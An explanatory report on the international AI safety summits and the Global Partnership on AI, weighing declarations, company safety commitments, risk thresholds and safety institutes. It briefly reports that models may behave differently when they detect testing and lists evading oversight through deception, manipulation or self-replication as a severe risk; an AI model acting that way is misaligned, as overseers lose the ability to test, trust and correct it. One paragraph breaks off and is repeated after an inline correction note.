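# International AI safety summits and the Global Partnership on AI: what they have achieved for safety standards

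## What the summits and the Global Partnership on AI are

The international AI summits are meetings where governments and AI companies discuss the most advanced AI systems and issue joint statements about them. Four have taken place since November 2023. The Global Partnership on AI is an older, lower-profile forum that governments launched in 2020. It is now part of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation through which mostly wealthy countries coordinate economic policy. Neither forum can pass a law or fine a company. They produce agreed texts, reports and working relationships, so their value for safety depends on what others do afterwards.

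### Why governments began to meet in 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 about 100 million people were using it each month. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts the alarm that quickly followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The three also met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June.

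Governments also knew too little about the most advanced models. Shortly before the summit, Sunak pointed out that only the companies that built these models were testing them, and said that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". In the same speech he declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The meetings relied on voluntary agreement largely because the British government wanted outside scrutiny of the models soon but was not ready to compel it. The EU was already writing binding rules in its AI Act.

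The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, sets out the agenda for the Bletchley summit. Officials chose to focus on misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over systems that do not follow human intentions. They left bias, misinformation and job losses to national policy and existing international work, and named the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI among the bodies already dealing with other harms. The summits and the Partnership therefore began with different subjects, although many of the same governments take part in both. One of the five objectives for Bletchley was to find areas for joint research, including the development of "new standards to support governance".

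### Timeline

- June 2020: Governments launch the Global Partnership on AI, with the OECD as its host.
- November 2023, Bletchley Park: Twenty-eight countries and the EU, China and the United States among them, issue a joint declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI.
- May 2024, Seoul: Sixteen companies promise to publish policies on severe risks, and 27 countries and the EU agree to work on shared limits.
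- July 2024: The Partnership and the OECD combine their work on AI in a single body of 44 member countries, which grew to 46 when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.
- February 2025, Paris: France hosts the AI Action Summit, where, in the judgement of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, speakers stressed the benefits of AI over its risks.
- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
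- June 2027, Geneva: Switzerland will host the fifth summit on the 21st and 22nd, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).
- 2028: The United Arab Emirates will be the host, as the Swiss president said in New Delhi in remarks that appear in the Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

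The abbreviation "GPAI" has two meanings in this field. At the OECD it stands for the Global Partnership on AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act uses it for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The EU's "GPAI Code of Practice" is a guide for companies that build such models and is not a product of the Partnership.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. British officials used nearly this wording before the first summit, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) repeated it, with a provision for some specialised systems. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 has long since fallen behind, and no list exists to settle doubtful cases. For the AI Act,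 EU legislators initially set a fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations used in training, which only a handful of models exceeded at the time. A fixed threshold is easier to apply but goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was the first to propose such policies.

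Most frameworks centre on a *risk threshold*, a level of capability or risk set in advance at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds: a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is a demanding condition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, found that AI companies, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, typically do not state their thresholds as explicit numbers.

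An *AI safety institute* is a state body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain created the first in November 2023, with £100 million of public money, and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Such institutes were a practical response to Sunak's complaint that AI companies were marking their own homework, because they can carry out *pre-deployment testing*, in which someone outside the company tests a model before its release. Britain passed no law requiring developers to hand over their models, so the institute depended on their cooperation.

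That cooperation is a *non-binding commitment*, a public promise that creates no legal duty and carries no legal penalty if broken. The Seoul companies described their promises as "voluntary commitments". A company that breaks one may still damage its reputation or provoke regulators.

### Three things called a safety standard

People use "standard" loosely in this field. The OECD describes its AI Principles of 2019, a set of broad aims such as fairness, transparency and safety, as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Engineers use the word for documents that run to detailed requirements. In the press release that closed the Seoul summit, the UK government's placeholder

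[Correction: the paragraph directly above broke off at a faulty source marker. Delete it; the full paragraph follows.]

People use "standard" loosely in this field. The OECD describes its 2019 AI Principles, which set out broad aims such as fairness, transparency and safety, as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Engineers use the word for documents that set detailed requirements. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release that closed the Seoul summit, refers to a push for "global standards" without specifying the kind. In the widest sense, a safety standard is any agreed statement of what a developer must do, measure or show to count as acting safely. It may be a voluntary norm, a technical standard or a legal duty.

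To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may ask it questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, for example, only an internet connection. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps.

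The Seoul ministers agreed, as a voluntary norm, that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They did not define how much help is meaningful, and companies have set different thresholds, so a model could cross one and not another. Anthropic's threshold concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers added harm "at severe scale", against a baseline without generative AI.

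Industry and government bodies have tried to narrow the gap, again through voluntary measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, published a consensus threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum cautioned that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory, and that crossing the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidelines with an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

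A technical standard would specify methods in more detail. It is a document, adopted by a recognised standards body, that sets out requirements or methods in a form that can be checked. For an uplift trial, it might specify the number of participants, the tools open to the comparison group, the time limit and the result that counts as a failure, so that a second laboratory could repeat the trial and reach the same verdict. The EU has no such standard for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the news service MLex, reported that the European Commission was delaying work on one, possibly leaving companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. European bodies have finished a standard on a related subject, quality management for high-risk AI systems. That standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on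 quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

According to the passage METR quotes, California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer still chooses the thresholds, but if it ignored its own biological threshold, it would be breaking the law as well as a promise. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* presents the code as a bridge until technical standards exist. Because a legal duty can be vaguer than a voluntary norm about the test a developer must meet, a claim that a summit "produced standards" means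 little unless it specifies which kind.

### From an agreed text to less harm

For a forum to make AI safer, its agreements have to lead to action. The usual route starts with an agreed text. Developers then change their conduct, outsiders check that conduct, legislators make the promise binding, and in the end less harm occurs. Each step needs separate evidence. The order can vary, since a parliament may legislate before anyone has checked whether developers kept a voluntary promise.

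The documents and lists of signatories are good evidence of which wording governments could agree on at the time, and it was significant that China and the United States accepted the same wording at Bletchley. The documents and signatures are not evidence of what happened afterwards. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration were not the developers whose conduct was at issue, so their signatures do not show whether any developer ran another test or held back a model.

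Dated company policies and the record of model releases can show whether companies changed their conduct. There is some evidence that they did on biological risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is harder to say how much of this the summits caused. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the Seoul meeting, and Ritchie and colleagues describe the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from them. A company that had no framework before May 2024 and published one by the Paris deadline is a better test of the summit's influence, though customers, investors or the prospect of regulation may have influenced it more.

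Checks on conduct produce institute test reports, audits and scored reviews of company policies, but these records are limited. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, and they cite a study that found companies kept some earlier voluntary promises and neglected others. Test results may also be unreliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently in each.

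Researchers can look for the summits' influence on binding rules by comparing the text of laws, codes and technical standards with what the summits agreed. Shared wording suggests influence but does not prove it, since legislators and summit negotiators may both have borrowed from the same company policies.

Harm is the hardest to measure. Incident records help where harms are frequent, as with fraud. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would look much the same with or without safeguards. Judging the summits' effect also means comparing actual harm with the harm that would have occurred without them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect risk management or outcomes.

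## What the Bletchley Park summit agreed

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the first agreed text of the summit series. The next day a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies endorsed a statement on testing models. British officials also issued a summary of the discussions and had published a long paper on safety practices the week before the summit, but no other government endorsed either. Fewer governments backed the documents that were more specific about what developers should do.

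### The Bletchley Declaration

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments accepted that the most advanced general-purpose models carry risks of their own. People might misuse a model on purpose, or a model might act against human intentions in ways its developers could not control. The governments thought these risks arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies had warned about in May. They also called bias, privacy and other familiar concerns critically important, but they set an agenda only for risks from the most advanced models.

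That agenda has two parts. The governments would first identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. They would then build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country would write its own policy, and they expected their approaches to differ with national circumstances and laws. They listed greater openness from developers, ways of measuring models, tools for testing them and more expertise inside government under this second part. A safety standard would need all of these, but the governments did not specify any of them.

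The verbs are even weaker. The firmest, "resolve", appears four times, always about what governments would do with one another: work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and sustain a dialogue. The governments affirmed that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and went on to "encourage" openness about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times, including in the central promise on frontier risks, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to judge whether it ever needs to act.

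The Declaration contains no test that a model must pass, no risk threshold and no deadline. The only future date it gives is 2024, for the governments' next meeting, and the word "standard" does not appear. If a developer had found in early 2024 that its new model gave expert help with a dangerous pathogen, and had released it without telling anyone, it would have gone against what the Declaration encourages but would not have broken any requirement in it. New Zealand joined on the same terms on 23 October 2024.

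Fortune (2023) found the lack of firm commitments unsurprising because the declaration was the first of its kind and a compromise between rivals with conflicting aims and legal systems. A narrower group went further on the second day, which supports that explanation.

### The statement on safety testing

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies that took part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eighteen of the countries that agreed to the Declaration, including China, India and Brazil, did not take part, and neither did any Chinese company.

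Reuters reported on the day that China was not on the list and had not joined the second day's talks. China's science ministry then said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's high-level meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants. China was not a party to the testing statement, and Britain declined to explain why.

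The governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should take place before and after release and cover dangers to national security and public safety as well as serious harms to society. Responsibility rests first with the country where a developer works, so it fell mainly on the United States, home to most of the leading companies. Other governments kept their powers to protect their citizens and could expect to receive test results for models to be deployed in their countries, where sharing was safe and appropriate.

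Most of these undertakings are conditional. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", work with others that had "aligned interests" and take account of international standards "where possible". They also planned to work towards shared testing methods and to "develop in due course shared standards in this area". The latter is the clearest promise of a safety standard in any text governments endorsed at Bletchley, but it has no date, no named body to do the work and no description of what the standards would contain.

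The companies promised less in writing than the publicity suggested. The statement makes developers responsible for devising and running safety tests, but it does not commit any company to handing over a model before release. The British summary of the summit is firmer, stating that companies agreed to support appropriate independent testing of their next models. Sunak (2023) went further in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announcing a "landmark agreement" and saying that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers reported a "joint agreement" for frontier models to undergo safety tests before and after release.

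Because of these differences, a company that released its next model without any outside test would have gone against what Sunak announced, but it could have argued that it had not broken the written statement. The parties also left out the details that would settle such an argument: which models count as the next generation, how long testers should have, how much access they need and what happens if they find something dangerous. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed voluntary commitments in the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, but said that they would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

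### Measurable standards, put off until later

The strongest language on standards is in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which reports agreement on the need for common international safety standards, which "should be scientifically measurable". British officials wrote the summary to reflect discussions among about 150 participants, and they did not record who agreed. The summary is good evidence that the idea had support among participants, but it is weaker evidence of any government's position than the Declaration, which does not mention the idea.

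One example of what "measurable" might mean is a suggestion made at the summit that governments could limit how often a machine may "fail or surprise". Testers would measure this in a way that others could observe and repeat. Such a rule might, for example, cap the number of times a model gives forbidden instructions in 10,000 attempts to extract them. None of the Bletchley texts contains such a number.

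The sentence on measurable standards belongs to a list of eight "more ambitious policies" that participants put off to later meetings. Three of the others would have changed the position of developers most:

- **Legal force.** Several participants thought that governments would eventually have to turn the existing voluntary commitments into law or regulation.
- **Proof of safety before release.** In certain circumstances, governments would presume a model dangerous until someone had shown it to be safe. They could apply this to the models of the day or only to those above a capability threshold, which would act as a gate.
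- **Testing during training.** Governments would test models early in training, and would have tools to forecast a model's abilities before training began. A developer could then learn of a danger before it had a finished model that someone might steal.

Participants also discussed election interference, the fair distribution of AI's benefits and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They debated open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Some saw particular dangers in these models, while others thought they could help innovation and transparency, including in safety research.

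Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France but set up no working group to prepare them, so progress depended on what the next hosts wanted to discuss. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) found that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities rather than a consistent theme, which made postponing the ideas riskier than it may have looked at the time.

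Participants discussed the role of technical standards and noted the work of several standards bodies, including ISO. Britain and others also praised the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI for their evidence and policy guidance, and welcomed India's upcoming term as the Partnership's chair. But participants did not ask any existing body to write measurable standards, or give the Partnership or a standards body any other specific task.

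### The British list of safety practices

The most detailed account of safe conduct came out on 27 October, five days before the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) sets out practices for developers in nine categories:

1. "responsible capability scaling", or managing risk as models become more capable
2. evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
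3. reporting information about models to governments and others
4. security, including protection of model weights, the files that hold a trained model
5. ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. labels or other identifiers for AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. prevention and monitoring of misuse
9. checks on training data

Many leading companies had already made commitments on six of these in July 2023, as part of a voluntary set announced by the White House. The first category was the most important addition, because it describes most of what later became known as a safety framework. A developer would assess a model's risks before building it, set risk thresholds in advance, and decide which safeguards each threshold required. It would also prepare to pause if the model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

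Officials also said that a usable threshold should rest on specific observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. They conceded that the science of testing was too young to produce a fully reliable set of such observations. They therefore advised developers to set lower "buffer" thresholds that would trigger action early, and to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well as planned tests.

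The advice on outside testing was to give testers enough time, the ability to train the model further, and access to a version without its safeguards. Testers who can examine only the finished product learn how well it refuses dangerous requests, but not what the model could do if a user got around those refusals.

The paper is close to a safety standard in substance, but it was not binding. Officials described it as a potential menu for a very small number of companies and said the government was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". No other government endorsed it.

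### How the companies answered

The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading developers in September to publish their safety policies. Six published theirs on the same day as the British paper, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and a seventh, Inflection, followed before the summit ended.

Within days, a group of 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the six original policies with the 42 practices they counted in the British paper. They gave a policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

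| Company | Score | Main reason for lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little on checking its training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy still unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | Weak on sharing information and outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Weak on securing model weights and monitoring misuse |

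The gaps the companies shared are more informative than the ranking. Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. None of the six met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that its wording might be too vague to separate good conduct from bad.

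In calculating the percentages, the reviewers gave every practice the same weight, so labelling AI-generated images could count for as much as preparing to halt a dangerous training run. They also scored companies on their written policies rather than their actions. Anthropic's score of 82% means that its policy closely matched the British list, and a different list would have given a different score.

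A second review, MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, assessed whether the policies were good enough rather than whether they matched the government's request. MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people, and Soares wanted an indefinite pause on progress towards such systems. He judged that none of the policies was "close to adequate" and would have failed all six companies. He and Gray ranked the companies in broadly the same order as the first review, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Meta at the bottom, but because the two reviews used different standards, they disagreed about whether the best of the companies was acceptable.

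Gray also found the written answers hard to compare. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another up to $20,000, but he could not tell whether the difference mattered, or whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. Soares concluded more broadly that a company's behaviour matters rather than its answers to a government, and he proposed panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk that each company creates. The British paper recommended outside checks on specific models and policies but proposed nothing like his panels.

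### The British and American institutes

Two governments also set up AI safety institutes. Britain launched its institute on 2 November by making its Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, and also asked it to share information with other governments, companies and researchers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that companies' own tests had no common standard of quality and that outsiders could not verify the results. It also said that only a government could test for some national security risks, because the work requires secret knowledge.

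Ministers gave the institute narrow powers. It was "not a regulator", would not run pass-or-fail tests or declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their models, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute. Even so, the institute had a research team, and ministers promised to maintain its annual funding for the rest of the decade if the need continued. Its first milestone, to have its testing process ready for the models due in 2024, was more definite than anything in the Declaration.

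The American announcement came a day earlier, during Vice President Kamala Harris's visit to Britain. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the new institute would be part of NIST. It would write guidelines and benchmarks, test models for dangerous capabilities and prepare technical guidance for regulators. It was more directly linked to standards than its British counterpart. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models among the institute's tasks.

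The summit probably deserves only part of the credit for either body. The Taskforce dated from April 2023, and Sunak had announced the British institute before the delegates arrived. The American institute supported an executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The summit offered a deadline, an audience, and a reason for the two bodies to plan joint work from the start. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023) notes in a later update.

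### A diplomatic achievement or an empty text

Sunak considered the signatures an achievement in themselves. He said that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never reach an agreement with it, and that both were wrong. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, noted that headlines had focused on the "remarkable feat" of bringing China, the EU and the United States together when they agreed on little else. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, thought the range of signatories showed more room for agreement than people often assume. He added that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps, and he hoped the next summit would produce a consensus on international standards and monitoring.

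The opposing view is that the governments agreed on very little. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, an Australian commentary, dismissed the Declaration as a collection of "commonplace platitudes" that added nothing to the OECD's principles or to the Recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted in 2021. Hall and Ray, despite their praise, suspected that governments could agree more easily on vague long-term risks than on misinformation or copyright.

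At Bletchley, China and the United States accepted that the most advanced models might cause catastrophic harm and might escape their developers' control. The critics are right that the two countries had agreed a shared text on AI before, since both belong to the G20, which had already agreed principles based on the OECD's. But the subject was new, because the earlier texts set out broad aims for AI in general. The Bletchley agreement gave later negotiators a shared description of the problem, though not a standard for dealing with it.

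There is also some evidence that signing marked a change of position for at least one government. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor recalled that the Australian minister who attended had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article that June. In August a senior adviser had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Australia endorsed both the Declaration and the testing statement less than three months later. This is one contributor's account, and it cannot show whether the government changed its position because of the summit or had already done so.

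Commentators viewed the summit's results as a whole more favourably than the Declaration alone. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill (2023) pointed to the testing agreement, the institute, the commissioned scientific report and the promise of further summits. He judged that two weeks earlier these results would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible, though the aims were narrow. Even the Lowy commentary acknowledged that the testing statement could have more substance than the Declaration if companies genuinely cooperated.

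The signatures and wording of the Bletchley Declaration cannot show whether its signatories changed their conduct. In the documents from those weeks, the closest thing to a change is that seven companies published safety policies after a minister asked them to. This made the companies more open, but the only finished policy on capability scaling among them, Anthropic's, dated from September, before the summit began.

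## What the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits agreed

In Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, companies and governments put risk thresholds and a deadline into the summit texts for the first time. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for their own models. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to propose shared ones before the next summit, in Paris. The companies' promises are still the most specific safety standard to come out of the summit series. The ministers' plan failed. Governments agreed on no threshold in Paris in February 2025 or in New Delhi in February 2026, and neither summit's declaration mentioned the plan.

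### The eight company commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai's signature was a step forward because no Chinese company had taken part in the testing statement at Bletchley. The UK government last added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports twenty signatories, including two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

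The companies all promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. This is the easiest promise in the series to verify, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date. Eight of the twenty companies had still not kept it by late 2025. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they explained their reasons in public.

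The text archived by AGORA contains eight numbered commitments:

1. Risk assessment: companies will assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before they deploy it. They need to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, such as those by their home governments, but again "as appropriate".
2. Thresholds: companies will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and will monitor how close a model comes to them. Trusted outsiders should contribute, including home governments "as appropriate". Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
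3. Mitigations: companies will "articulate" how they will choose and apply safeguards, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights. They promise to describe their safeguards but accept no minimum strength for them.
4. Action at a threshold: companies will set out the processes "they intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold. They will go on developing or deploying it only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below that level. "In the extreme", if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
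5. Improvement: companies will keep investing in their ability to do all of this. They will "take into account" international standards, which is weaker than a promise to follow them.
6. Accountability: companies will keep to the first five commitments and assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. Each company judges for itself what is sufficient.
7. Public transparency: companies will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share what they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate".
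8. Outside involvement: companies will explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess the risks of their models, the quality of their frameworks and their adherence to them. A company that involves nobody can keep this promise by admitting it.

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments. One use makes checks optional while a model is still in training. The other three limit the role of outsiders in testing models, helping to set thresholds and receiving confidential information. The companies also affirmed a separate list of existing good practices that includes "internal and external red-teaming", so they did promise in writing to let outsiders attack their models. But they did not specify who the outsiders would be, how much access they would have or whether they would finish before release. The companies had therefore still not signed any text that matched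 Sunak's announcement at Bletchley that governments and companies would test new models together before release.

The fourth commitment is the boldest, because companies rarely agree in advance that they might have to abandon a product. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it as a strong promise that puts emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. However, each company sets its own threshold, tests its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

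A company might decide that a model would pose an intolerable risk if it could guide a science graduate through making a dangerous virus, then find in testing that its new model can. If the company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and concludes that the remaining risk is below its threshold, it can release the model without breaking the commitment, even if an outside expert could get past the filter in an afternoon. Releasing the model after concluding that the safeguards were inadequate would clearly break the commitment, but outsiders might never learn of that conclusion.

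The companies also left themselves free to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe" or "deploy", so a company could argue that it has not deployed a model that only its own staff use.

Despite these gaps, the commitments went well beyond anything agreed at Bletchley. The British list of practices had included deciding in advance when to stop. Seven months later, 16 named companies publicly promised to do this by a set date.

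### What the governments signed in Seoul

On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries had endorsed the testing statement at Bletchley. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and merely notes the companies' commitments. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders set out an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety, which led to the network of AI safety institutes. They also intended to promote "the development and adoption of international standards", but did not say what the standards should cover or which body should develop them.

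The next day's Ministerial Statement was more specific and had more signatories. Chinese officials joined the ministers' discussions but did not sign. The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One was giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval.

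The ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. These need separate tests, since a model could pass one and fail the other. Testers might measure capability by instructing a model to deceive its overseers and checking whether it succeeds. They would measure propensity by giving it ordinary work and checking whether it deceives anyone unprompted. The ministers did not name cyberattacks, although the Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity alongside biotechnology.

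They also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that were developed in their countries and could pose severe risks. They planned to share test data "as appropriate" and work together on safety testing guidelines through their safety institutes. These aims resembled those of the Bletchley testing statement, but 27 countries shared them instead of ten.

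To develop shared risk thresholds, the ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. Their ambition was "developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, so they did not promise to adopt any thresholds, or even to complete the proposals. The UK government described the outcome more firmly, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Donelan explained that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would work out where risks become severe.

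Shared thresholds could have closed one of the largest gaps in the company commitments. Under the second commitment, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. If the governments had formally agreed how much help with a biological weapon is too much, outsiders could have compared each company's threshold with that limit. Without one, they can compare it only with other companies' thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interpreted the ministers' plan as a sign that regulators were ready to challenge limits the industry had set for itself.

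### What became of the shared thresholds

Much of the follow-up took place at the OECD. Between August and October 2024, it ran an expert survey with 166 participants and a public consultation with 45. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds might be useful, how to measure real systems against them, and what to require of a system that exceeded one.

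Researchers presented the early results in November to an OECD expert group, which met straight after a plenary of the Global Partnership on AI. According to the OECD (2025), respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted different thresholds for different purposes, all enforceable and open to outside verification. They also identified serious obstacles: the people setting thresholds may have conflicts of interest, nobody has reliable methods for estimating the risks or measuring the capabilities, and experts disagree about what should happen when a model breaches a threshold.

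Members of the expert group questioned whether thresholds are always the right tool. They gave the example of speed limits, which make sense if the danger rises substantially above a certain speed. Any cut-off is harder to justify where a risk grows steadily. Some members also distinguished how much risk a model creates, which is a question for evidence, from how much risk a society should tolerate, which is a value judgement that better tests will not settle.

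On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session on thresholds at an engineering school outside the city. The OECD's announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cited the Seoul ministers' ambition. Speakers came from organisations including Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the British institute, and some were specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace engineering.

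The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session, explains why the comparison with older industries is difficult. The US aviation regulator allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Aviation has long records of flights and failures, whereas frontier AI systems are new, change constantly and can do many different things, and there is little data on past incidents. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began to discuss thresholds.

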